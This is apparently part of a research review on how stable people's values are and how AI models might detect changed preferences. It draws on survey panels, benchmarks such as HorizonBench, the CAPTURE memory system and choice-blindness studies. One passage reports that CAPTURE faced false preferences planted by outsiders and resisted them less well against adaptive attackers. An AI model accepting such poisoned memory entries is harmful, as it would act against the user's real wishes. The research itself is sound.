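| Correlation between waves 1 and 3 | Reliability | Stability | Why neighbouring waves correlate at only 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
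| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Noise alone |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.69 | Noise and change |
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 | Change alone |

The results are sensitive to small errors in the correlations. If r13 were 0.55 instead of 0.5, stability would be 0.84. Sampling error alone could produce a difference of that size, since r13 has a standard error of about 0.04 in a sample of 400 people.

The formulas also assume that the noise in one wave is unrelated to the noise in the others, that reliability is the same in every wave, and that a person's next change depends only on their current position. If someone misreads a question the same way every time, the first assumption fails, and the method will count the misreading as part of their true position. The third fails when someone changes their mind and later drifts back, in which case the method will count the temporary change as noise.

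Even when the assumptions hold, a population's stability doesn't show whether a particular person changed. A stability of 0.69 could mean that 69% of people kept exactly the same position while the other 31% ended up somewhere unrelated to where they began, or that everyone drifted a little. If everyone moved the same distance in the same direction, stability would be 1, because their relative positions wouldn't have changed.

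### Lasting updates and settled positions

Heise's method assumes that real changes carry forward from one wave to the next. Kiley and Vaisey tested this assumption by comparing two models. In the "active updating" model, a person starts from their last answer and adjusts it, and the adjustment lasts. In the "settled dispositions" model, a person has a fixed baseline, and any movement away from it wears off.

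The models make different predictions about a third answer. If people update, the best guess is their second answer, and the first adds nothing. If people are settled, both earlier answers are equally informative, so the best guess is the average of the two. Kiley and Vaisey combined the predictions in one equation:

expected third answer = α + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

The number β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ measures how much more the second answer counts than the first. If everyone is settled, φ is 0.5, and if people update and answer without noise, it is 1. The correlations in Heise's method also determine φ. In the worked example, where r13 is 0.5, φ would be 0.68.

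Kiley and Vaisey fitted the equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as abortion, race, churchgoing and trust in banks. The survey ran three panels between 2006 and 2014, each with three rounds of interviews over four years. For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of the 183, about 40%, the data did not favor any other value over 0.5.

φ can be close to 0.5 even when some people are updating, because noise pulls it towards 0.5. If neighbouring waves correlate at 0.6, a φ of 0.55 implies a correlation of 0.57 between the first and third waves (r13). Heise's method then gives a stability of 0.90 over the four years, which is high but allows for some change.

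Kiley and Vaisey also estimated how many people had made a lasting change. One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three waves of the survey, 257 changed their answer between the first wave and the second. If all 257 had merely wavered, about half of them, or 129, would have given their new answer again in the third wave, but 147 did. From the difference, they conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed a lasting change.

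This estimate is probably about half the true figure, because it counts the people who really changed among those expected to split evenly. If x people changed and kept their new answer, only the other 257 − x wavered, so x + (257 − x)/2 = 147. That gives x = 37, or 1.6% of the sample. Without this correction, Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change in less than 1% of people for most questions, and in no more than 5% for any. The correction would raise these limits to roughly 2% and 10%.

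The abortion figures also show that a single person's answers reveal little. Of the 147 people who changed their answer and then repeated the new one, only about 37, or one in four, had really changed their views. Most of the others had probably given an unusual answer in the first wave. A monitor that takes one early answer as the donor's baseline would likewise mistake some unusual answers for the donor's real views, and then report changes that hadn't happened.

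### Replies and longer records

*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) returned to the same questions with a method that uses more of the data. The first method could not use responses from a person who gave the same answer twice and then a different one. The second method uses the position of the answer that differs from the other two. If people's views are settled, any of the three answers is equally likely to be the different one. If people update their views, it should usually be the first or the third, since a person who changed once would not answer yes, no, yes.

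Vaisey and Kiley analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 datasets. For each one, they compared the best settled model with the best updating model, with a penalty for extra parameters. The settled model did better in 71% of cases and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating model did better in all three panels for only three questions, which asked about reading a newspaper, going to bars, and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it. Vaisey and Kiley caution that a better result for the updating model shows only that some people changed, and that their method can't estimate how many.

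Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objected that such short panels would miss slow change. He used six long-running panels and modelled each person as changing at their own constant rate. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that these data covered between 3 and 36 years. Of the 428 questions Lersch examined, the evidence favoured lasting change for 297 and settled positions for 112.

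Lersch's changes were small, which may explain why the two sets of results look contradictory. On average, people moved about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. At that rate, people would move about 0.03 standard deviations over the four years of a General Social Survey panel, which would be very hard to distinguish from noise.

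Edelmann and colleagues think the dispute arose because both sides were asking whether people change at all. With enough people and enough years, the answer is nearly always yes. They instead estimated how much of the lasting variation between people comes from changes during the panel and how much from differences that existed when it began. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, change was common but usually accounted for only a small part of that variation. What two adults thought ten years ago therefore usually explains more of their disagreement today than what has happened to them since. The differences at the start include every change people made before the panel began, so the result doesn't mean that people's views are fixed in childhood.

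### When lasting change is more likely

Kiley and Vaisey found consistent age differences in 22 of the 108 questions that showed any updating. In most of these, people aged 30 or younger updated more. There was no sign of updating after 30 on whether most people can be trusted, or on whether people call themselves liberal or conservative. But on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, people over 30 updated more. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not form a clear view on such matters until they have to face them.

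Major public debates can also change people's minds. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed individuals updating their views, in a period when leading Democrats and some Republicans came out in support of same-sex marriage. Public opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted a great deal in those years, but few individuals seem to have changed their minds about it, so most of that trend probably came from younger generations replacing older ones.

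Evidence on particular life events is thinner. Kiley and Vaisey found some updating on the ideal number of children and on whether children should obey or think for themselves. They suggest, but did not test, that becoming a parent could be the reason. Lersch attributes lasting change to events such as moving to a new environment or taking on a new social role, but Edelmann and colleagues point out that he did not measure these directly. They also cite a study of education and morality by Broćić and Miles. Its largest effect was a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations in moral relativism among people who completed graduate degrees in the humanities, arts and social sciences, compared with people who had no college education. That is almost three times the average change Lersch found over a decade, but still modest.

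Some lasting changes in people's answers are not changes in their values. The question with the highest φ was about people's confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. In the panel where the presidency passed from Bush to Obama between the first and second waves, φ was 0.95. In the panel conducted entirely under Obama, it was 0.57. The wording stayed the same, but after the handover the question referred to a different administration. For the donor, the equivalent would be a change in the menu of options.

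Other changes last because something outside the person sustains them. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, which gives them a reason to go back. Changes of party, which can involve public registration, also lasted better than changes of political outlook, which people can make privately. If the donor set up a standing order for the local shelter, the gifts would continue every month whether or not the donor's values had changed. A monitor should therefore not treat persistence alone as proof that a person's values have changed.

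### A prior for the monitor

The abortion question gives a rough starting figure of 1.6% for the chance of a lasting change over two years. This is probably high for a typical attitude, because φ was higher for this question than for three quarters of the others. At that rate, the donor's chance of a lasting change over ten monthly gifts would be about 0.67%. With the likelihood ratio from the earlier calculation (22.5 before rounding), the probability that the donor has changed is then 13%, compared with 19% when the prior was 1%.

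The rate is measured over time, so the chance of a change point at each choice depends on how often choices are recorded. In Bayesian change-point detection, a rate of 1.6% in two years means one change point in about 1,500 gifts for a monthly donor. For a person whose assistant records 50 choices a day, it means one in about 2.3 million choices. If the assistant used a hazard rate of 1% per choice, it would assume that the person's values change every two days on average.

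Even if each value rarely changes, the chance that a person changes at least one can be substantial. If an assistant tracked 20 values, and each had an independent 1.6% chance of changing within two years, the chance that at least one would change is 28%, and the assistant would still have to work out which one had changed.

These figures measure attitudes and habits, which are only indirect evidence about values. Some of the lasting changes will have come from new information, which would make the true rate of value shifts lower than 1.6%. But a value can also shift without changing any survey answer, which would make the true rate higher. For example, the donor could come to care somewhat more about neighbours and still agree that charity should go where it does most good. The panels support a low prior, and a higher one for young adults, but not a precise number for either.

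### What people keep clicking on

Records of online behaviour can show what happens from week to week, which survey waves two years apart can't, and they are closer to what an AI assistant would see. *PersonaMem-v3* sorts its 1,554 records of sustained engagement into four patterns.

| Pattern | Share of records | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced | 77% | Keeps returning to the same category of content |
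| Diminishing | 13% | Gradually loses interest |
| Emerging | 8% | Engages more and more with something new |
| Bursty | 1% | Engages heavily for a short time |

The bursty pattern may be rarer here than in ordinary life, because records of sustained engagement are unlikely to include many brief interests.

The percentages don't give a base rate for lasting change. The data cover only 30 days, so a "reinforced" interest is one that lasted a month. The users are also artificial. To protect privacy, the dataset's creators at Meta pooled the histories of about ten people with similar interests and drew users from each pool. An interest may therefore seem to fade because different people's activity went into different parts of the record.

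A larger problem is that engagement measures attention better than values. Only about 5% of the signals were explicit, such as likes and saves. The rest were implicit, and almost 64% of the raw events were skips. As *PersonaMem-v3* acknowledges, a person may skip a post because they are busy or distracted. People also watch things out of habit, out of curiosity, or because an algorithm put them in the feed. The donor might watch every video about a flood in their home town without caring more about neighbours than before, or give faithfully to a distant clinic without ever watching a video about it. A gift is better evidence of the donor's weights, because money given to one cause can't go to another, whereas watching a video takes only a little time.

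*A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses viewing time as one possible measure of how strongly a person prefers an option. In its model, a person is more likely to choose an option again the more often and the more intensely they have chosen it before.

When each choice makes similar choices more likely, lasting differences can arise by chance. Suppose a person has watched one local story and one foreign one, and the probability that they choose a local story next always equals the share of local stories so far. In the long run, that share will settle at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Two people who follow the same rule can therefore end up with opposite habits. Their early choices may suggest a trend, although the rule never changes. Recommender systems can strengthen this effect by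 offering more of whatever a person has already watched.

### Why a burst takes time to classify

*PersonaMem-v3* explains that a burst of interest may reflect a short-term need, curiosity about an event, or the start of a long-term interest. If the donor suddenly makes several local gifts after a flood, a temporary response and a lasting shift would predict those gifts about equally well. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore close to 1, however many gifts there are. The explanations differ only in their predictions about whether the local giving will continue.

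Suppose nine in ten bursts are temporary, and half of the remaining temporary ones end every two weeks. The table shows how the probability of a lasting change rises as a burst continues.

| Time since the burst began | Probability of a lasting change |
|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 10% |
| 2 weeks | 18% |
| 4 weeks | 31% |
| 8 weeks | 64% |
| 12 weeks | 88% |

Counting events can't replace this wait. *PersonaMem-v3* accepts a preference as long-term only if it scores at least 20 on explicit evidence or 50 on implicit evidence, with one point for each explicit action and half a point for each implicit one. A short-term interest needs a score of only 3. These thresholds filter out isolated clicks, but an enthusiastic user could give 20 likes in one evening. A monitor that receives 50 choices a day will detect a burst much sooner than one that receives one a month, but it may still have to wait weeks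 to determine whether the interest lasts.

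## Tests of AI assistants that must notice a changed preference

Records of real behaviour rarely show when or why a preference changed, so researchers usually can't use them to check an assistant's guesses. Instead, they give a simulated person a list of preferences, generate months of conversation from it, change some of the preferences at a known point, and score whether an assistant follows the new ones.

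In an example from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a simulated restaurant owner is getting over a breakup in September. The assistant comforts her with a story, and she asks for "more stories like that". By November, after a fire at the restaurant and a national award, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks for a boost of confidence, and the assistant has to choose among five replies. The correct one is a three-step plan. Another tells a story, which would have been right in September, so an assistant that chooses it has probably relied on the old preference.

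### Announced and unannounced changes

The difficulty of such a test depends on how the user reveals the change. The drift detector in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* relies on people announcing their changes and looks for phrases such as "used to". A literal search for that phrase would also match "the shelter I used to walk past".

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, grade each planted change as visible, latent, or not signalled at all. For example, a user who has started reading in the mornings might mention finishing most of a book before six, without saying that this is new. Half of the changes contradict the old preference, a fifth leave it valid and add to it, and the rest fall in between. About 10% of the 250 simulated people never change. They serve as a control group, because any change an assistant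 detects in them is a false alarm.

In HorizonBench, life events change the user's preferences. The user tells the assistant about the event but doesn't say how their preferences changed. In one case, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then wants direct answers. Later conversations sometimes reveal the new preference, but often the event is the only clue.

### What HorizonBench found

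The test has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Each user's history covers six months and is about as long as a 400-page book.

Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks to decide how often life events should change a simulated user's preferences. Participants regularly described something new they planned to do, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated these on a seven-point scale before the event and two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. In the simulation, each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences.

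Response noise may account for much of the survey figure. If each rating had an independent 13% chance of moving three points at random, about 18% of events would qualify even if none had any effect. That much noise is plausible, given that 14% of ratings switched sides when people answered the same moral dilemmas again. Planned events that did not happen could have provided a comparison, but Li and colleagues left them out of this calculation. Their participants were also unusual, since 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

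The researchers tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8% of the time. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below that level because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the history, so a model that ignores the history is likely to choose a wrong reply more often than it would by guessing.

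All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 percentage points. The models chose correctly 25.1% of the time when a preference had changed and 27.9% when it had not. Most of their errors have little to do with change, because the models usually failed even when the preference had stayed the same.

When the models got a changed preference wrong, they chose the reply that suited the old one 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that models hold on to outdated preferences. But the excess comes mainly from conversations written with OpenAI's o3, one of three language models the researchers used to write the test. The rate was 38.2% on those questions, against 25.7% and 24.6% for the other two. The models' tendency to choose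 the old preference may depend partly on how o3 writes.

A follow-up experiment better shows where the difficulty lies. It tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. The researchers varied how much of the history each model received, and in one version added a sentence in which the user states the new preference outright.

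| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six months | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a statement of the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help either model, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Stating the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon, which suggests that both often failed to infer it. But GPT-6 Astra still chose wrongly half the time after the user had stated the change, so inferring it is only part of the problem. Some of the remaining errors may come from the replies themselves, because the two models matched the researchers' label only about 82% of the time when asked which preference a single reply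 suited.

People can usually infer the new preference from the event. Li and colleagues gave three annotators the user's old preference and the conversation about the event, and a majority of them picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions. Their task was easier than the models' because they knew which preference and event to consider.

Only 15% of life events in HorizonBench's simulation change a person's preferences, so an assistant that took every promotion or illness as a sign of new preferences would usually be wrong. The benchmark is less suited to catching this error, because a wrong answer about an unchanged preference doesn't show whether the assistant inferred a change that didn't happen or never knew the preference.

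Many assistants search a user's history for relevant passages instead of rereading all of it, which made the results worse. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% with the full history to 42.2% with a keyword search. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking passages at random would have found it for 22.1%. A conversation about a promotion doesn't mention how the user likes advice to be written, so a search for that preference misses it. In the donor's case, the best clue might be a conversation about a flood in their home town, which a search for "charity" could easily miss.

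### Errands for a changing user

In *VitaBench 2.0*, the assistant acts on behalf of simulated users by ordering deliveries, arranging visits to shops and restaurants, and booking travel, with 66 software tools to choose from. The 56 users have more than 2,000 preferences between them. A preference may appear, lapse or change between tasks, and the assistant has to work this out from conversations and from logs of searches, orders and reviews.

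Some of these records are deliberately irrelevant or misleading. In real life, for example, a person who avoids spicy food may order it for a guest, and a monitor that treated every order as evidence of the person's own tastes would wrongly record a new preference.

Assistants are also inconsistent from one attempt to the next. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, run without step-by-step reasoning, completed an average of 45.6% of the tasks over four attempts. It completed 65.2% at least once, but only 26.7% all four times. A monitor built on such a model might flag a change on one run and miss it on the next, given the same user record. These scores cover the whole task, including tool use, so they don't show how many failures came from a missed change.

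### Acting on a preference or checking it first

An assistant that suspects a change has options besides following the old preference or the new one. Dey and colleagues distinguished five ways of replying and asked annotators in five languages which they preferred. The annotators read 500 conversations in which a preference was established, had become uncertain, or had been superseded by new evidence.

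| Reply | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the stored preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Drops the old preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Even when new evidence had overturned the old preference, annotators chose the reply that dropped it only 26% of the time. In 68% of cases, they chose a reply in which the assistant asked, checked or offered options. However, they were judging other people's conversations and might be less patient with questions from their own assistant.

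The researchers counted a reply as acceptable if it used one of the approaches that people often chose in that situation. They had eight models write replies. On average, 83% were acceptable when the preference was established, 37% when it was uncertain, and 48% when it had been revised. Picking an approach at random would score 60% under uncertainty and 80% after a revision, because three of the five approaches are acceptable in the first case and four in the second. The models did worse than this because they kept acting on the stored preference, which was the main approach in 59% of their replies under uncertainty and 52% after a revision.

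The models could usually recognise a better reply. When they had to pick one of four replies, two of which were acceptable, they picked an acceptable one 82% of the time under uncertainty and 84% after a revision. When told which approach to use, they used it in 95% of replies, but they were bad at choosing a suitable approach without help.

General advice did little to fix this. Showing the models examples of good replies raised their score by 4.7 points when the preference had been revised but lowered it by 3.4 points when it was established, so they had mostly become more cautious in both cases. Training worked better. In four open models, Dey and colleagues could tell from the model's internal activity whether a preference was established, uncertain or revised, with 80.5% accuracy, but this information seemed to have little connection with the model's replies. They therefore rewarded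 the models during training for internally preparing the approach that people prefer in that situation. The share of acceptable replies rose to 65.5%, compared with 55.5% after similar training without this reward.

Acting on a stored preference can be a mistake even when the preference is current. Annotators sorted the models' failures into seven types. When a preference was established, the most common failure was applying it where it didn't belong (31%). Under uncertainty, the most common was failing to ask (39%), and after a revision it was relying on outdated information (25%). For values, applying a preference where it doesn't belong matters most, because a value bears on many choices. An assistant that had recorded the donor's concern for distant strangers might let it influence its advice when the donor asks whether to move home to look after a parent. The record of gifts has almost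 no bearing on that decision, and the donor may want to make it without being told what their past self would have preferred.

### Keeping beliefs on different timescales

Hossain and colleagues designed their assistant, CAPTURE, to decide how much a new statement should change what it has stored. It sorts beliefs about the user into three layers, and its confidence in a belief fades at a different rate in each layer unless new evidence confirms the belief. The half-lives below are calculated from the daily rates the researchers chose.

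| Layer | What the donor's entry might be | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Wants each pound to do as much good as possible | 69 days |
| Contextual | Gives locally at neighbourhood events | 7 days |
| Transient | Wants to help with tonight's flood appeal | 1.4 days |

After nine days of silence, the stable entry would keep 91% of its strength, the contextual one 41%, and the transient one 1%. An odd remark made after the break would therefore be compared with a strong record of the donor's values and almost no record of last week's mood.

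The stable layer fades much faster than values appear to change. A belief left unconfirmed for a year would fall below 3% of its original strength, whereas the survey panels suggest that most attitudes would not have changed in that time. The researchers chose the rates by testing them on episodes of 12 to 20 turns, with a median of eight hours and a maximum of 14 days between events. No episode could last a year, so the test gave them no reason to choose a slower rate.

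When a new statement contradicts a stored belief, CAPTURE can keep the old belief, add a new one, narrow or revise the old one, hold the statement back, or ask the user. It revises a belief in the stable layer only after confident evidence from two separate sessions, or three confident statements in one session. CAPTURE stores held-back statements where they can't affect replies, and deletes them after 14 days if nothing confirms them.

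Unlike Bayesian change-point detection, CAPTURE also has to determine whether the statement came from the user. It learned from labelled examples to choose among the six actions.

The test of CAPTURE uses 480 episodes from 96 simulated users who were not in the training data. Some episodes contain no change, and others contain sudden, gradual or recurring changes or context switches. Others contain sarcasm, typing errors and weak hints, none of which should alter the assistant's memory. The test also includes false preferences planted by outsiders. CAPTURE usually resisted these, but less often when the attacker had adapted to it.

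| Method | Genuine updates followed | False updates |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the most recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Replace any belief that a new statement contradicts | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Accept only what arrives through the user's own messages | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| A simpler model trained on the same labels | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

The recency rule follows slightly more of the genuine changes, but it also accepts more than four times as many false ones. The two columns aren't quite comparable, because the first measures the assistant's replies and the second its memory. In memory, CAPTURE accepted 88.2% of genuine changes and the recency rule accepted 93.8%. If one contradictory statement in ten reflected a genuine change, 52% of CAPTURE's updates would be correct, compared with 20% for the recency rule. If only one in a hundred did, the figures would be 9% and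 2%.

Most of CAPTURE's advantage over the simple rules comes from training on labelled examples, since the simpler model trained on the same labels does nearly as well. The layers help with context switches, where the right response is usually to narrow a belief. CAPTURE narrowed the belief in 71% of these cases, while the method that replaces contradicted beliefs did so in 4%.

Most of the genuine changes that CAPTURE missed were only hinted at by the user. This error is hard to remove because the test also contains weak hints that an assistant is supposed to ignore. An assistant that acted on every hint would catch more genuine changes but also make more false updates.

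The labels are also open to dispute. They come from the program that generated the episodes, and people who independently labelled 720 of the events agreed with the program 83.6% of the time.

### When asking is worth it

Hossain and colleagues prove a condition for when an assistant should ask. Let p be the probability that a change is genuine. If the assistant updates its memory without asking, it is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it keeps the old belief, it is wrong with probability p. The best it can do unasked is to choose the less likely error. Asking has a cost, κ, because it delays the answer and takes up the user's time, and the user's reply is misleading with probability ε. The assistant should ask when

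κ + ε < min(p, 1 − p)

In the simulations, asking a question reduced the usefulness of the conversation by 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the simulated user's answers were wrong 8% of the time. Adding the 0.094 and the 0.08 error rate gives 0.174, so asking is worthwhile when the probability of a genuine change is between 17.4% and 82.6%.

The table applies this to the donor, starting from the 13% probability of a shift after four local gifts in ten. Each further local gift multiplies the odds by 4.

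| Evidence | Probability of a shift | Chance of error without asking | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four local gifts in ten | 13% | 13% | Keep the old model |
| One more local gift | 38% | 38% | Ask |
| Two more | 71% | 29% | Ask |
| Three more | 91% | 9% | Accept the change |

The proof covers claims that are either genuine or planted, but the same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no question if both errors are equally bad. Often one error will be worse than the other. If wrongly redirecting the donor's money were three times as bad as missing a real change, it would still be better to ask at 91%.

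An assistant that is usually unsure may do better to ask every time. In a set of matched genuine and planted claims, the researchers estimated that the best rule based only on a claim's timing and source would be wrong about 33% of the time, well above 17.4%. They call this comparison illustrative because they measured how much usefulness is lost by asking, while the theorem is stated in terms of errors, and they have not shown that the two scales match. The 8% error rate comes from simulated users, whose answers were generated from preferences the researchers had written down. A real donor may not know whether their values have changed, and being asked may affect their answer.

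CAPTURE estimates a probability for each of its six actions, rather than applying this condition directly, and asks when the entropy of those probabilities exceeds 1.24. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread, and is 0 when one action is certain and 1.79 when all six are equally likely. If the probabilities were 40% for revising, 30% for narrowing, 20% for keeping and 10% for holding back, the entropy would be 1.28, and CAPTURE would ask.

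But if CAPTURE were evenly divided between keeping the old belief and revising it, the entropy would be only 0.69. It would then pick one without asking, although it would be wrong half the time. An even split among three actions gives 1.10, which is still below the threshold. The researchers chose the threshold to limit questions to one in every twelve interactions. This protects users from constant interruptions but leaves out some of the cases where a question would help most. In the test, 79% of CAPTURE's questions were warranted, and it asked 70% of the questions it should have.

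### Forty real users

Hossain and colleagues also collected conversations from 40 people, who each used an assistant with no lasting memory four to six times over two to three weeks. After each session, the participants labelled every preference the software had extracted from their messages as genuine, temporary, specific to a context, or incorrect. The researchers then replayed the conversations to CAPTURE and the other methods.

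CAPTURE's replies beat those of a model with no memory in 67.5% of comparisons, compared with 63.0% for replies from the method that replaces contradicted beliefs. The participants rated CAPTURE's replies 4.1 out of 5 and the other method's 3.8. Both differences were statistically significant, so CAPTURE's advantage does not depend entirely on simulated conversations.

The participants never used CAPTURE, so the study can't show how people respond when an assistant questions them about their preferences. When CAPTURE asked a question during the replay, it received the participant's stored label, which counted as correct by definition. Participants never saw the preferences that the software failed to extract, so nobody counted them. The published results report the quality of the replies, but not the share of the participants' genuine changes that each method followed.

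Three weeks is also too short to see many values change. The panel data on abortion suggested a rate of lasting change of about 1.6% in two years. If each of the 40 people had 20 values that changed at this rate, we would expect about 0.4 lasting changes across the whole group in three weeks. The changes in the study were therefore almost certainly in tastes, tasks or circumstances.

### From reply styles to values

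The preferences in these tests are mostly about convenience and style. About three quarters of the occasions for conversation in HorizonBench are emotional support, storytelling or romance, and the questions are about preferences such as whether the user wants a story or a plan. Dey and colleagues cover hotels, films, restaurants, and the tone and format of advice. A user who becomes a chief executive and wants shorter answers may have less time but the same values. Such a change would be closer to a context switch than to a value shift under the definitions used for the donor.

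Mistakes about style are also easier to correct than mistakes about values. A user who gets a story instead of a plan notices at once and can ask again. If an assistant misjudges how much the donor cares about neighbours, each recommendation may look reasonable, and the donor may follow the advice for years without seeing a pattern.

Changes in preference are easier to detect in simulated users than in real people. In HorizonBench, a preference stays the same until a life event replaces it with a clearly different one. The simulated donor would always give abroad until March and always give locally after that. Real people contradict themselves even when their values haven't changed, and the lasting changes in the survey panels were mostly small. A high score on these tests would therefore not show that an assistant could detect a modest change in a real person's values. A low score is more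 informative, because an assistant that misses large, clear changes is unlikely to notice small ones in a noisy record.

Simulations also supply a correct answer where real life may not have one. The program that generates the user specifies, for example, that a promotion has led the user to prefer direct answers, and scores the assistant against that. The three annotators employed by Li and colleagues all chose the intended answer for only 70% of the questions, even though they could see the old preference and the event. When the question is about a value, the person whose value it is may be undecided too.

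The survey behind HorizonBench could be more useful for studying values than the test itself. Its 160 participants rated the same 52 preferences seven times, and more than half of these preferences concern matters such as risk, achievement and making sacrifices to help others. Seven rounds are more than enough for the three-wave method of separating noise from change. The participants also predicted their own future ratings and, when a prediction was wrong by two points or more, could explain why. Researchers could use these explanations to check how often people attribute a changed rating to a change in what they care about.

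## What happens when people are told their views have changed

An assistant that suspects the donor's values have changed can tell the donor, ask, or do nothing. Telling the donor could help, because people are often wrong about how their views have changed. It could also do harm, because people sometimes adopt a view after hearing that they already hold it.

### Why people might need to be told

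Goethals and Reckman (1973), in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes*, asked high-school students for their views on busing pupils to desegregate schools. They later put the students in discussion groups with a planted participant who argued for the other side. Many students changed their minds and then recalled their first answers as close to their new ones. A donor who changed in this way might sincerely believe they had always favoured neighbours, and would learn otherwise only from the record of gifts.

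Memory can also exaggerate change. Ross (1989) argued in *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories* that people reconstruct a past attitude from their present one, using a theory of how much attitudes change. Someone who expects stability will remember too little change, and someone who has just finished a self-improvement course may remember too much.

People may also misjudge how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, found that people of all ages thought they had changed more in the past ten years than they would in the next ten. This gap could come from overestimating past change rather than underestimating future change. The small changes in the long-running survey panels suggest that people who expect to stay much the same are often right.

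A record of choices could also show people what their choices depend on. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft. Afterwards, participants ranked urgency as the most important consideration, slightly ahead of the effort of writing. But the strength of their preference for AI help, as measured by their choices, had a correlation of 0.60 with effort and about zero with urgency. Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections at the end.

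This is weaker evidence that people don't know their own priorities than it looks, because the correlations describe the whole group. If half the participants wanted help with urgent emails and the other half insisted on writing those themselves, urgency would matter to everyone but have a correlation of zero. The difference in predictive accuracy was also small. A rule based on participants' stated priorities predicted 57.7% of their choices, a rule that weighted every consideration equally predicted 58.9%, and one based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%. A gap of that size does not justify trusting the fitted weights over the donor's own account of their giving when the two conflict.

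### Accepting a choice one did not make

The main risk of telling people that they have changed is that the report causes the change. The most striking evidence comes from experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice when someone attributes to you a choice you did not make.

In the original 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials they used a sleight of hand to swap in the rejected one. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down.

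*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes a computer version of the experiment with 32 people in Singapore. Each person chose between 20 pairs of faces and explained ten of the choices in writing. For five of those ten, the computer showed the rejected face as the chosen one. Participants noticed 17% of the swaps as they happened. Noticing one swap made people more alert, but seven of the 12 people who noticed one still missed a later one.

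About six minutes after choosing, participants rated every face separately, without any reminder of which they had picked. Twenty-five of them rated the faces again online about 16 days later. The table shows how much higher they rated the face they had actually chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of their own ratings.

| What happened after the choice | Six minutes later | 16 days later |
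|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| They saw the chosen face and explained the choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| They saw the rejected face and explained it as their choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

False feedback reduced the preference by 0.30, but on average people still preferred the face they had originally chosen. This effect was gone after two weeks. Truthful feedback raised the preference by 0.23, so an accurate report to the donor about recent gifts might strengthen the pattern it describes, at least for a while. The experiment can't separate the effect of the display from that of the explanation, because participants always got both or neither.

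In earlier work, Johansson and colleagues found that people's ratings moved towards the swapped face, but they always asked about the supposedly chosen face first. A tendency to rate the first face higher would have produced the same result. In the Singapore study, Taya and colleagues showed the faces in random order and still found a shift.

False feedback can change political attitudes as well as opinions about faces. Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked people for their positions on political issues and secretly moved some of the answers to the opposite side. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. Their attitudes moved towards the altered answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had to give arguments for the altered position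 than among those who only had to confirm it.

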